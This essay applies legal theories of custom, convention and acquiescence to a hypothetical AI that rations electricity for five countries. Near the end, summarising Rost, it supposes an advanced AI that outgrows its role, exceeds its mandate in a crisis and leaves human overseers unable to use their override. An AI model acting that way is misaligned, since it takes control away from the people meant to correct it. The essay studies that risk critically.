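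Detection is one of eight conditions in Norman and Trachtman's model. Others include the gains from cooperation, the number of states, their patience, and how often and for how long they expect to deal with one another. Adding states does not always make cooperation harder, since some arrangements, such as common technical standards, become more valuable as more states join. The grid scores well on most of these conditions. It has only five members and frequent shortages, and the system publishes its reasons in advance, so an operator would find it hard to hide a departure from them.

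Norman and Trachtman also object to the contrast between law and self-interest. If we assume that only self-interest moves states, and define law as something separate, then law cannot move them, but this follows from the definition, not from evidence. In their account, a customary rule works by changing which actions are in a state's interest. It defines what counts as cheating and links the conduct to the rest of the legal system, so a state that breaks the rule puts other legal relationships at risk.

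They concede that *opinio juris* has no role where states' interests simply coincide or where one state simply coerces another, though they suspect such pure cases are rare. Their model shows only that custom could affect states' behaviour, and they present it as a source of hypotheses to test. The dispute therefore has to be settled one practice at a time. Goldsmith and Posner's general conclusion is too strong, because a state can have an interest in following a rule and also accept it as law, but they were right to ask what states would have done without the rule.

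### What costly conduct would show

The grid system might have spared the hospitals without any rule, as a by-product of what it optimises. Suppose it minimises the compensation that operators pay after each cut, and hospitals claim more than anyone else. The system will then keep the hospitals supplied. If a new insurance scheme takes over the hospitals' claims, the system will start to cut the hospitals off, although nobody has changed the program.

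The 12 failures could help to test this explanation. Suppose, as before, that hospitals were at risk in only 60 of the 2,000 shortages. If the 12 failures were the cases where sparing the hospital would have cost the operators most, the record suggests that operators spared hospitals only when doing so was cheap. If the failures came from wrong addresses in a database, and were as common in cheap cases as in expensive ones, cost does not explain the pattern.

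According to the United Nations commentary, conduct that goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. Convenient conduct is likely whether or not a rule exists, so it is weak evidence of one. Suppose that when keeping a hospital's power on is easy, operators who recognise no rule do so in 95 percent of cases, and operators who recognise one do so in 99 percent. An easy case in which the hospital keeps its power then favours the existence of a rule by a factor of only 1.04. If the figures for difficult cases are 10 percent and 80 percent, one difficult case in which the hospital keeps its power favours a rule by a factor of 8. That is slightly more than 48 easy cases would provide together, even if each were an independent decision. In the grid example, the decisions were not independent because one program made them all.

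The sacrifice has to come from the states, because only their acceptance counts. A costly allocation may not be a sacrifice by the system, since its objective may simply give hospitals more weight than the cost. A better example would be an operator that could override the allocation but instead shuts down a smelter in its own country, and compensates it, because a foreign hospital would otherwise lose power. Another would be all five governments refusing a vendor's update that would drop the exemption and save the operators several million euros a year. For the mandate, the equivalent would be an operator that has its own plan for keeping its capital lit but applies the system's allocation because it thinks it has no right to make the decision itself.

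Even when a government makes a sacrifice, it may act out of compassion or fear of bad publicity rather than a sense of obligation, so the reasons it gives at the time still matter. Suppose one of the 12 failures cut off a foreign hospital and the government responsible pays for the damage. It has accepted a duty if it pays because the neighbour was entitled to the supply, but not if it calls the payment a humanitarian gesture. The best evidence would come from the country that objected in the first year, because it cannot be deferring to a system whose authority it denies. If that country let its own districts lose power to keep a neighbour's hospital running, and said it owed the neighbour this under international law, convenience would be a poor explanation.

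## How conventions bind the British crown

Unwritten rules can also bind people without becoming law, and the best-known examples are the conventions that govern the British monarch. A bill that has passed both houses of Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, which the monarch may legally withhold. The monarch also has the legal power to appoint the prime minister and dismiss ministers. By convention, the monarch assents to every bill, appoints whoever is best placed to command a majority in the House of Commons, and follows ministers' advice. He can encourage or warn his ministers, but gives way if they insist.

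If King Charles refused assent to a bill, it would not become law, and the courts would have to say so. Politicians of every party would still accuse him of breaking the constitution.

### How law and practice came apart

Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill. In March 1708, after news that a French fleet was carrying the Stuart claimant to Scotland, she rejected a bill to arm a militia there. Her ministers advised her to refuse because they feared that the militia would join him. Her refusal was therefore consistent with the later rule that monarchs follow their ministers' advice.

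Three centuries without another refusal are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because for much of that time monarchs had easier ways to stop a bill. In 1801 George III opposed letting Catholics sit in Parliament so firmly that his prime minister, William Pitt, resigned, and no such bill reached the king. Like the shortages that never put a hospital at risk, bills blocked this way are not evidence of restraint.

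The monarch's freedom to choose ministers lasted longer than the veto. In November 1834 William IV became the last British monarch to dismiss a government when he removed Lord Melbourne's Whigs, who still had a majority in the Commons. Some historians think Melbourne partly invited the dismissal. Robert Peel formed a Conservative government and called an election, in which his party gained seats but not a majority. He resigned in April 1835 after repeated defeats in the Commons, and William had to take Melbourne back.

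Peel's failure gave later monarchs a practical reason for caution, but not yet a rule. A king who keeps a government only because its replacement would soon fall is acting from convenience. By 1913 the argument had changed. George V was wondering whether he could refuse assent to a bill for Irish self-government, and the Conservative opposition leader, Andrew Bonar Law, had told him that he could. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, answered that monarchs had in the last resort accepted their ministers' advice for some two hundred years. He was using the record as a standard for the king's conduct, which is what Hart meant by the internal point of view. But Bonar Law did not share that view, so even after two centuries the rule was not completely accepted. The king gave his assent in 1914.

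The office of prime minister grew over the same period without anyone founding it. From about 1717 George I stopped attending most cabinet meetings, and a minister came to lead them instead. Historians usually count Robert Walpole, who led the government from 1721 to 1742, as the first prime minister. Walpole denied in 1741 that he was one, because his opponents used the title to accuse him of taking too much power. His legal office was First Lord of the Treasury. The first statute to mention the prime minister dates from 1917 and concerns Chequers, a country house for the prime minister's use. A salary under that title followed in 1937. By then prime ministers had been choosing ministers and directing governments for generations.

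### Jennings's three questions

In *The Law and the Constitution*, the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed the standard test for a convention. He asked what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. The first two questions correspond roughly to practice and *opinio juris* in the International Law Commission's account of custom, which has no counterpart to the third.

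Jennings gave the three questions different weights. He thought one precedent could be enough if there was a good reason for the rule, and that a long series of precedents without a reason would prove nothing unless the people involved clearly regarded themselves as bound. The legal scholars Perry and Tucker, in *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions*, infer from this exception that a reason is not strictly necessary. On their reading, a convention needs less practice behind it when there is a good reason for it.

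They also find that the question about belief runs into the chronological paradox, so they replace belief with acceptance in Hart's sense. Before any rule exists, people can accept for practical reasons that monarchs ought to follow advice, without being mistaken. A convention then exists when the people it covers follow it often enough and enough of those who run the constitution accept that it ought to be followed. This solution works better for conventions than for custom, because nobody has to accept a convention as law.

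In the grid example, the hospital rule meets Jennings's test better than the mandate does. If hospitals were at risk in 60 shortages, the system spared them in 48, so the rule has a modest number of precedents and an excellent reason. The mandate has 2,000 precedents, but operators approve the allocations mainly to save time. A better reason would be that five operators working from five different lists could overload the network, so one list has to be final. But that list need not come from the system, since a committee of engineers could write it just as well.

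### The Patriation Reference

The most thorough judicial use of Jennings's test comes from Canada. Its constitution was a British statute of 1867 that gave Canadians no way to amend the basic terms of their federation, so they had to ask the British Parliament for each change. In October 1980 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau announced that his government would request a final set of changes without the provinces' agreement. These changes would add a charter of rights and an amending procedure, and end Britain's role. Eight of the ten provinces objected, while Ontario and New Brunswick supported him.

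Three provinces took the matter to their own courts of appeal. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, judges in Manitoba and Quebec favoured the federal government by 3–2 and 4–1, while all three judges in Newfoundland ruled against it. Nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada then heard the appeals together in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981 (Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec)*, usually called the Patriation Reference. They had to decide whether the law required the provinces' agreement to changes affecting provincial powers, and whether a convention required it.

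The judges held by 7 to 2 that the federal government could legally act alone, but by 6 to 3 that convention required the provinces' agreement. Lederman, in *The Supreme Court of Canada and Basic Constitutional Amendment*, points out that only four judges were in both majorities. Two others thought that law and convention both required agreement, and the remaining three thought that neither did. Fewer than half the judges therefore held the combined view that Trudeau's plan was lawful but unconstitutional.

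The six judges who found a convention worked through Jennings's questions. For precedents, they relied on five amendments between 1930 and 1964 that directly changed provincial powers, each with the agreement of every province whose powers it changed. As evidence of belief, they cited a 1965 federal policy paper, which stated as a general principle that Parliament would not request such changes without first consulting the provinces and obtaining their agreement. They found the reason for the rule in federalism, since a federal government that could change provincial powers alone would have the provinces at its mercy.

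The three dissenters read the same history differently and thought Canada had never been a pure federation, because the federal government could, for example, disallow provincial laws. Lederman suspects that each judge's idea of Canadian federalism influenced the result. If so, Jennings's test is less neutral than it looks, because it requires a reason for the practice, and people who disagree about a constitution's purpose will also disagree about which practices have a good reason.

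The precedents suggested that every affected province had to agree, but the six judges required only "a substantial measure" of agreement. They said that politicians should settle the degree, but that two provinces out of ten were plainly too few. Only Saskatchewan had argued for this middle position. A convention can evidently rule out one course of action without specifying what would satisfy it.

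The seven judges in the legal majority accepted as law only what they found in statutes and judicial decisions, and they denied that a convention could become law through long use. Lederman thinks this too narrow, and notes that even these judges admitted that custom makes international law. In the grid example, if the five countries were instead provinces of one federation, the practice that might create a legal duty between states could create only a convention, on the Canadian majority's view.

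### What the ruling achieved

The court could declare the convention but could not enforce it. Russell (2011), in *The Patriation and Quebec Veto References*, recalls that Trudeau's justice minister at first threatened to use the legal permission and ignore the rest of the ruling. But Trudeau soon said that he would meet the premiers again. Talks opened on 2 November 1981, and within days he had agreed on a revised plan with every province except Quebec. The changes took effect on 17 April 1982.

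Trudeau's return to the talks is weak evidence that he felt bound by the convention, though Russell counts it as evidence. Trudeau's government had denied before the ruling that any such rule existed, and it had promised to abide by the court's decision. The government also needed the British Parliament to pass the changes, and a committee of its House of Commons had recommended that Parliament act only on the wishes of Canada as a federation. Trudeau may have respected the court or feared a refusal in London more than he accepted the convention. Lederman gives most of the credit to the court, and argues that politicians will usually comply once a respected court has declared what a convention requires.

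The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Veto* (2019) explains that Quebec first claimed that convention required every province's consent, which would have given each a veto. Quebec then argued that its own consent had been necessary, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim in December 1982. The judges found no sign that federal and provincial leaders had ever felt bound to obtain Quebec's consent, and they avoided deciding whether the principle behind the claim was sound.

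Russell objects to this silence, since Quebec is home to one of Canada's founding peoples and had a serious argument for special treatment. Under Jennings's test, the court could stop where it did, because a convention that rests on practice needs some acceptance, however good the reason for it. But Russell also observes that the other governments went ahead without Quebec, which showed that they did not feel bound. Courts should be wary of that kind of evidence, because politicians could escape any convention by breaking it if ignoring an alleged rule proved that the rule did not exist.

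The Canadian cases would help a defender of the grid system's mandate in one respect. A local custom among five states must be accepted by all five, whereas a convention needs acceptance only from enough of the people who run the arrangement. One country's objection in the first year would therefore not necessarily prevent a convention from forming, though ignoring it could still do harm. Russell believes that the settlement without Quebec broke a bond of trust, and in 1995 the province came within about one percentage point of voting for independence.

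### Why a convention binds anyone

Jennings's test identifies conventions but doesn't fully explain why anyone should obey them. One explanation is that they express constitutional morality. Dicey called conventions a body of "constitutional or legal ethics", and the six Canadian judges thought their main purpose was to make the legal constitution work according to the values of its time. On this view, the monarch should assent to bills because an elected parliament ought to make the laws. This explains why conventions change when political values do, and why a pointless habit of the court at Windsor doesn't become one. But if democracy alone requires the monarch to assent, it is unclear what the convention adds.

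Jaconelli (1999), in *The nature of constitutional convention*, treats conventions as social rules that govern relations between political parties or between institutions of government, not relations within a single party. This helps explain why politicians accept limits that frustrate them in government, since the same limits protect them in opposition. By convention, a new British government does not read the papers of the previous government if it came from another party. Ministers could win arguments by opening those files, but they expect to lose office one day and want their own files to stay closed to their successors.

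This explanation depends on rivals who expect to trade places. A party that expected to govern forever would have little reason to respect its predecessors' files. The monarch and the prime minister never trade places, so the crown must benefit in another way, perhaps by keeping its position in exchange for staying out of politics. In the grid example, the five countries have a reciprocal relationship with one another, since each will sometimes need its neighbours to give up electricity for its hospitals, but they have no such relationship with the system, which will never be in the position of a household without power.

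More generally, conventions may not create obligations at all. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, gives the example of the rule against driving on the left. A driver who ignores the rule will endanger other people, which everybody already has a duty not to do, so the convention only changes what that duty requires. If all conventional obligations work this way, the monarch's duty to assent is just an application of some older duty, such as the duty not to cause a constitutional crisis.

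Monti thinks that some obligations are conventional in a stronger sense. In his account, you have an obligation when others may properly demand an action from you and blame you for not doing it. He argues that a shared practice of making such demands can, under certain conditions, make them proper, even if the practice itself is no reason to do what is demanded. The conditions matter because some conventions are unjust. One of Monti's examples is a convention of returning escaped slaves to their owners, which a person hiding a slave has a duty to defeat.

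The case of an engineer who wants to override the grid system shows the difference between the two kinds of obligation. On a night when the other four operators are relying on the published allocation, using her private list could bring down the network, so she has a duty not to use it whether or not the system has any authority. On a quiet night, using it might be harmless. If her colleagues may still properly demand that she follow the allocation, her obligation is conventional in Monti's stronger sense. The system's mandate depends on whether they may make that demand on quiet nights, because on dangerous ones she would have the same duty to follow almost any published plan.

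### Conventions made by declaration

The conventions of the crown grew out of practice, but Perry and Tucker argue that politicians can also create a convention by announcing it. Their main example is the Ministerial Code, a set of rules for British ministers that began in 1945 as a collection of the prime minister's directives. It was long regarded as guidance, but after its publication in 1992, journalists and members of Parliament began to judge ministers by it. When critics accused the minister David Mellor that year of improperly accepting gifts, even his defenders argued in terms of the Code, and he eventually resigned.

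Perry and Tucker argue that a convention requires ministers to follow the Code, because they consistently follow it and accept that they ought to. Since the prime minister can change the Code without anyone else's agreement, they conclude that the convention gives the prime minister power to make rules for ministers. A new rule of constitutional importance binds ministers as soon as it enters the Code. In 1995 the Code gained a duty not to knowingly mislead Parliament. In 2007 an amendment made it compulsory, rather than voluntary, for departing ministers to seek advice about outside jobs.

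Jaconelli and several other scholars deny that anyone can create a convention by decree, because in their view a convention consists of matching conduct and expectations. They add that an agreement binds only the people who made it, while a convention also binds later holders of the office. Perry and Tucker reply that some people have authority to make rules for others, and that institutions can make commitments that outlast their members. They cite a 2013 written agreement between the UK's Supreme Court and the Ministry of Justice. They also cite the conferences at which Commonwealth governments agreed on rules for dealing with one another, so conventions can apply between countries as well.

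The two sides are closer than they appear, because Perry and Tucker also trace every declared convention back to one that grew from practice. If ministers began to ignore new entries in the Code, the prime minister would lose the power to add them. The two sides still disagree about the status of a new rule on its first day, and Perry and Tucker have the better argument, since a minister who misled Parliament the day after the 1995 amendment could hardly have used the rule's lack of precedents as a defence.

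Declared conventions would let an AI governor's mandate grow much faster. Suppose the grid operators have treated the system's operating notices as binding for years. A notice that extends the system's control from household supply to the output of power stations could then bind them the day it appears, even though no operator has ever followed the system on power station output. Whoever writes the notices, probably the vendor, would in practice have the power to extend the mandate. Perry and Tucker similarly worry that British conventions made deliberately by a few officials may lack legitimacy.

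### The system as crown or as prime minister

The British constitution suggests two ways to understand an AI governor. In one, the governor is like the crown, which holds power that practice restrains. Suppose the five countries had signed a treaty that let the system cut off any district for any reason, and the system had spared hospitals for so long that ministers came to regard cutting one off as improper. The treaty would still permit the cut, as the law still permits the king to refuse assent.

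The comparison with the crown suits questions about duties, but it assumes a legal power that the grid system does not have. It also leaves out how the crown came to be restrained. William IV took Melbourne back because the Commons kept defeating Peel. A convention of sparing hospitals would need people with comparable means of resisting the system, or at least whoever configures it.

If the system is like the prime minister, it only advises, but the people who hold the legal power must follow the advice. The operators would then be in the monarch's position, and approving an allocation would be like assenting to a bill. Such a power-shifting convention fits accumulated delegation much better, because it leaves the legal powers where they were and needs no founding decision. Nobody had to intend a new office when George I stopped attending cabinet or when the operators stopped reading allocations.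 The vendor could sincerely deny that its product governs anybody, just as Walpole may have been sincere when he denied being prime minister.

However, people may always follow advice without being obliged to. A king may take his doctor's advice as regularly as his prime minister's, but no constitutional rule obliges him to follow his doctor's. The operators' 2,000 approvals do not show whether they were obliged to follow the advice they received, unless some of them gave up plans of their own because they thought they had no right to change the allocation.

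Even if some did, the system would lack what justifies the British rule. As Lederman describes it, the monarch must follow the advice of ministers who have the confidence of a majority in the elected house. Ministers answer to that house, which can remove them. In March 1979 James Callaghan's government lost a confidence vote by 311 to 310, and the election that followed brought in Margaret Thatcher. The Queen's duty stayed the same, but the advice now came from Thatcher. If the elected house could not remove the adviser, the monarch's duty to obey would simply give the country another unelected ruler.

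Nobody elected the grid system, and voters cannot remove it. Operators who feel bound to follow "the system" will follow whatever the vendor has installed. Unelected experts do make important decisions in Britain, and the system's defenders could likewise say that skill justifies its authority. But the Bank of England, for instance, sets interest rates under a 1998 statute, the government sets its inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back.

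Practice might eventually establish a way to remove the system. Suppose a hospital loses power, three of the five governments then vote to suspend the system, the operators ration electricity by hand for a month, and everyone treats the vote as decisive. On Jennings's test, that one precedent might be enough to establish that the operators must follow the system only while most of the governments have confidence in it, because there is such a good reason for the rule. But suppose instead that an operator switches the system off, finds that nobody on its staff still knows how to ration electricity, and switches it back on within the hour. This would look like William IV's retreat in 1835, except that the operator would be restoring the system because it could no longer do the work itself, whereas Melbourne returned because an elected house preferred him.

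## When silence confers power

An operator whose staff can no longer ration electricity by hand will seldom object to the grid system's allocations. After six years and only one objection, the vendor's lawyers could argue that everyone else accepted the system's authority by saying nothing. International law and American constitutional law both allow such arguments under certain conditions. Lawyers call silence acquiescence when it counts as acceptance because the silent party knew what was happening, could have reacted and had reason to.

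Under conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's text, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to the United Nations commentary, a state is in a position to react only if it knows of the practice and has had enough time and ability to respond. If the practice was so public that the state must have known of it, no further proof of knowledge is needed. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's own rights or interests. Silence is especially strong evidence of acceptance after another state has taken concrete action that does immediate harm.

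These conditions exclude silence that has nothing to do with law, such as when a ministry doesn't answer a letter because it never received it. Even when all the conditions are met, a state can offer another explanation for its silence.

### Norway's fishing limits

The Commission's main authority on silence is the Fisheries case, which the International Court of Justice decided in its *Judgment of 18 December 1951* (1951). British fishermen stayed away from the Norwegian coast for about 300 years after complaints from the king of Norway, but they returned with trawlers in 1906. In 1935 Norway fixed the limits of the northern waters reserved for its own fishermen. It measured them from straight lines joining the outermost islands and rocks, which enclosed more sea than lines following the shore would have. Britain sued after Norway seized many British trawlers in 1948 and 1949.

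Norway had been drawing such lines since 1869, when it published a decree that drew one 26 miles long. France asked for an explanation almost at once, but Britain made no formal protest until 1933. Britain told the Court that it had not known of the Norwegian system. The judges replied that a North Sea state with a large interest in fishing and a tradition of defending the freedom of the seas could not have been ignorant of the decree.

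Britain had argued with Norway in 1911 after an incident involving a trawler, the *Lord Roberts*. The Court did not count this as an objection, because the argument was about the width of Norway's waters and its claim to one fjord. A protest keeps a state's silence from being treated as acceptance only if it addresses the specific claim at issue.

The Court upheld Norway's method by 10 votes to 2 and the individual lines by 8 to 4. It held that Norway could "in any case" enforce the lines against Britain because the system was widely known, other states had tolerated it, and Britain had long abstained from objecting. The judges had already found that straight lines suited a coast so broken up by fjords and islands, so Britain's silence supported a claim that was already lawful. They were less convincing about when Britain had reason to object. British trawlers did not return until 1906, so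 the lines had little or no effect on British fishermen for the first 37 years.

### Abstention in the Security Council

Silence can also enlarge a power that a treaty defines. The UN Charter now requires nine votes for a substantive Security Council resolution, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". On a literal reading, a resolution fails unless China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all vote for it. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, report that the future permanent members gave this impression at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the Charter, while still debating in private what an abstention would do.

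In April 1946 the Soviet representative on the UN Security Council abstained on a draft resolution about Spain, explaining that a vote against it would make its adoption impossible. The Council declared the resolution adopted. In August 1947 Britain abstained on a resolution about Indonesia and asked the other members not to treat this as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that members had long accepted this interpretation, and nobody challenged him. By the end of 1948 each of the five permanent members had abstained on a resolution that passed.

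South Africa contested the practice in 1970, when it was refusing to give up control of Namibia. The Security Council had asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed from South Africa's presence there, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained in the vote. The Court rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion. It found that permanent members had consistently accepted that abstaining does not block a resolution, and that a member who wants to block one need only vote against it. The UN's members had generally accepted the practice, which continued after they amended the voting rule in 1965.

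South Africa lost another argument because it had stayed silent. It claimed that the Council should have treated Namibia as a "dispute", which would have entitled South Africa to take part in the discussion. The Court held that South Africa should have objected when the agenda listed Namibia as a "situation".

The permanent members' silence is unusually informative because they were present and the practice reduced their own power, since withholding a vote no longer blocked a resolution. They could have stopped any of these resolutions by voting against it. The Soviet Union vetoed dozens of other drafts in the Council's first decade, so its abstentions were deliberate.

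The practice began with one country's abstention, but it eventually let the Council act without any permanent member in favour. While the Council had 11 members, no resolution could pass without a vote from at least one permanent member. After it grew to 15, the ten elected members could pass one by themselves, and in December 1973 they did, with four permanent members abstaining and China not taking part. The permanent members could tolerate this large change because any of them could still vote against the next resolution.

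### Historical gloss

American courts have a similar doctrine, historical gloss, under which long practice can settle what vague words in the Constitution mean. Whittington (2013), in *The Status of Unwritten Constitutional Conventions in the United States*, finds that the United States also has conventions, like those that shaped the British prime minister's powers. A gloss has more force than a convention because courts apply it as law.

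The classic statement of how silence can confer power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but thought that a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" could be a gloss on the president's power if Congress had long known of it and never questioned it. As an example, he cited the withdrawal of public land from private claims, which presidents had done 252 times in 80 years with Congress's knowledge, and which the Court had upheld in 1915. But he found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941.

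Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the same case has been more influential. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* explains that he thought a president's authority was greatest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when the president acted against its will. Between the two was a "zone of twilight", where Congress had neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson said that Congress's inertia might sometimes enable a president to act there. He was describing how power shifts in practice, and one can accept that description without treating inertia as consent.

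The Supreme Court relied heavily on historical gloss in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution lets the president fill vacancies temporarily during "the Recess of the Senate". In January 2012 Barack Obama used this power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break. All nine justices held the appointments invalid, but five of them, led by Stephen Breyer, read the power broadly because presidents had long used it that way. The five accepted appointments made in breaks during a session as well as between sessions, and appointments to posts that were already vacant when the break began. But they found so little precedent for appointments in very short breaks that they presumed any break under ten days too short.

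Congress had not always been silent. In 1863 it refused to pay recess appointees whose posts had fallen vacant while the Senate was in session. It relaxed the ban in 1940, and the majority took this as a sign of acceptance. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four justices outside the majority, compared the majority's reasoning to adverse possession, the rule that gives a squatter title to land if the owner waits too long to object.

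A lack of practice can also count against a power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6 to 3 that a 1977 emergency statute did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The decision rested mainly on the statute's wording, but Chief Justice John Roberts also pointed out that no earlier president had used the statute for tariffs in about half a century.

In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012), the law professors Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison questioned the inference that Congress accepts a presidential practice when it stays silent. The inference assumes that Congress will resist if a president takes its powers. But to reverse a presidential practice by statute, both houses must pass a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each. Members of the president's party may also care more about his success than about the powers of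 Congress. A legislature in this position can stay silent for decades even though most of its members disapprove.

Bradley and Morrison suggested that courts keep using historical gloss but look beyond statutes to less formal signs of disagreement, such as hearings and non-binding resolutions. Congress also has easier ways to resist than passing a law. The break in *Noel Canning* lasted only three days because the Senate was holding brief formal sessions, a device it had used since 2007 to prevent recess appointments. Such devices are a good answer where they exist, but they do not help with practices that only a statute could stop.

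Defenders of historical gloss can also argue that long use gives a practice authority with or without consent. Governments need settled ways of working, and a court that rejected a practice after 80 years would upset arrangements many people rely on.

### Burke and Hume on long use

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician and writer, made the best-known case for that view. In a 1782 speech against parliamentary reform, he said that the British constitution's sole authority was that it had existed "time out of mind". He borrowed the idea of prescription from property law, in which long possession can give a good title however the possession began. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he applied it even to governments that had begun in violence. Burke thought that institutions that had lasted for generations reflected what many people had learned from living under them, and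 that a nation should presume in favour of them over an untried plan.

Burke's presumption gives the grid system some support. Replacing a system that has handled 2,000 shortages with an untested one would be risky, and anyone who proposes doing so should have to justify the risk. But six years is much shorter than the generations Burke had in mind, and the vendor can replace the model before anyone has learned much from it. A presumption against hasty change also doesn't give the system a right to decide. The five governments could accept Burke's advice and still keep the power to remove the system whenever they had a good reason.

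In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the idea that long obedience shows consent. He rejected the argument that people tacitly accept a government by staying in its territory, because a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought that people can give implied consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice.

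Hume accepted that governments have authority. He based it on society's need for order, and he counted long possession among the main sources of a ruler's title, but he argued that neither is consent. An engineer who joined an operator in the fifth year, and has never seen anyone ration electricity by hand, is in much the same position as the man on the ship. Her silence is not a reason for her to follow the allocation, though she may have excellent reasons to do so.

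### The grid operators' silence

The governments in the grid example cannot easily claim ignorance. The system's reasons are public, and in the Fisheries case the Court did not let Britain rely on having missed a published decree. Operators who had the files on their screens and chose not to read them have even less of an excuse. All five governments must know that, in practice, the system decides who loses power.

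The operators may know much less about how the system decides. The Norwegian decree of 1869 drew a line that any fisheries official could find on a map, but the effect of 2,000 allocations may be visible only in the total. Suppose the poorest tenth of districts bears 30 percent of the cuts. No one could see this from a single file, and operators who approve the files unread will never add them up. Their silence is therefore better evidence of a mandate to ration electricity than of a mandate to ration it on the system's present principles.

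Dependence on the system weakens a government's ability to react. If a government has no engineers who can do the system's work, switching it off may black out the whole network, so leaving it on is little evidence that the government agreed. The vendor might reply that the government could still have written a letter, as Britain did in 1933, since a formal protest is enough in international law. It could add that the operators caused the problem by letting their staff forget how to ration. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the governments agreed. A minister who rejects the system's authority may see no point in a protest that he cannot act on, and the Commission allows for such explanations.

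It is also hard to say when the circumstances called for a reaction. Suppose the system at first gave operators three lists of districts to choose from, and after a year gave them only one. Later, one software update replaced the full list with a summary, and another cut the time for approval from an hour to ten minutes. No single change would have justified alerting a minister, but together they moved the decision from the operators to the system.

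Ministers notice blackouts, but a ministry that complains about Tuesday's cut is usually disputing the allocation, not the system's right to make one. Like the British complaints of 1911, such a complaint would not count as an objection to the mandate. By the same reasoning, the ministry's silence about Wednesday's cut would not count as acceptance of it.

The timing further weakens the case for acquiescence. In the early years the operators could still ration by hand, but the system only advised them, so it had no authority for them to reject. By the time the system was in effect making the decisions, the operators had lost much of the skill they needed to refuse them. The country that objected in the first year foresaw this. The other four did not have to foresee it, since the Commission's test concerns reactions to an existing practice, not to one that might develop.

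Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more extreme version of the problem, in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution has a limited constitutional role and there is a procedure for overriding it. In Rost's view, the override would be empty if people had the right but not the practical capacity to use it. The limits on the system's role would also erode. Legislatures would hand over new subjects because the system had done well with earlier ones, and each transfer would be properly authorised. In a crisis the system might exceed its mandate so successfully that people approved the step afterwards.

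Rost also argues that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still judge its record on inflation and replace its leaders. But if overseers cannot evaluate an AI system independently, they cannot follow its reasons, judge its record or contest its decisions.

The conditions for acquiescence have the same weakness. Operators who cannot work out an allocation themselves are less likely to spot an unfair pattern, less able to manage without the system, and less likely to recognise an update that takes a decision away from them. They may therefore stop objecting just when their silence is no longer good evidence of acceptance.

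Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of such systems, is describing a hypothetical case. The grid system is closer to a central bank than to Rost's superintelligence, because it publishes reasons that a trained engineer could follow. Its overseers are intelligent enough but lack practice, which the five countries could help them get.

### Making silence informative

Procedures can partly make up for a gap in expertise. Caputo notes that American judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision is correct, but they can check that the agency considered all the evidence. Lawyers call the strict form of this check "hard look" review. For AI systems that allocate resources, Caputo suggests requiring explanations, as well as human approval for very large shifts. Public comments also help, because the people affected by a decision often know things the decision-maker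 does not.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it has a limit here. Review works in American law because a court can set aside an agency's decision, whereas a review of the grid system would achieve little if nobody could act on its findings. But a comment procedure also makes it easier to infer acquiescence from a failure to object, because it tells people exactly what the proposal is, sets a date for answering and lets them object with little effort.

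Suppose the five governments, as well as their operators, receive notice that from January the system's allocations of household power cuts will take effect in each country unless its government suspends them. The notice lists the districts that have lost the most power under the present rules. Each country has rationed electricity by hand for a week in the past year and could do it again. Over six months, three governments object to a clause that favours data centres, the vendor withdraws it, and nobody objects to the rest.

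Silence of this kind could confer a mandate. The governments knew what they were accepting and could have managed without it, and their objections to the data centre clause show they were paying attention. Together with the years of practice, their silence would be good evidence that each country has a duty to the others to let an allocation stand. The mandate would cover household cuts but not, for example, power station output. A new model that rationed on different principles would need a new notice, and if the countries stopped practising allocation by hand, their silence about it would be much weaker evidence.

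The governments could also make the mandate expire every two years unless they renewed it, much as Rost's imagined system needs periodic reauthorisation. Nobody would then have to interpret their silence, because silence would end the mandate. But a mandate that depended on a vote every two years would no longer have emerged from practice alone.

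## Whether an AI system can treat an unwritten rule as binding

The grid system could hold a mandate without accepting anything itself, because a mandate depends on the people who follow its allocations. Its duties are less straightforward. If the system spares hospitals only because someone set it up that way, it resembles a thermostat, which has no duty to keep a room warm. Whether the system could treat the rule as binding depends on what counts as accepting a rule.

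### Public acts and criticism

States have no minds, so lawyers infer their *opinio juris* from what officials publicly do and say. Under this institutional standard, a foreign minister's public statement counts even if he privately thinks the rule absurd.

An AI system can produce something that looks like a public act. Suppose the grid system adds a line to each published allocation stating that it owes the districts 24 hours' notice. If a ministry published the same line, it would be good evidence that the ministry's government accepted the duty. Coming from the system, the line proves little, because nobody has decided that the system's output can express a position of its own, and there are no rules about who speaks for the system like those international law has for states.

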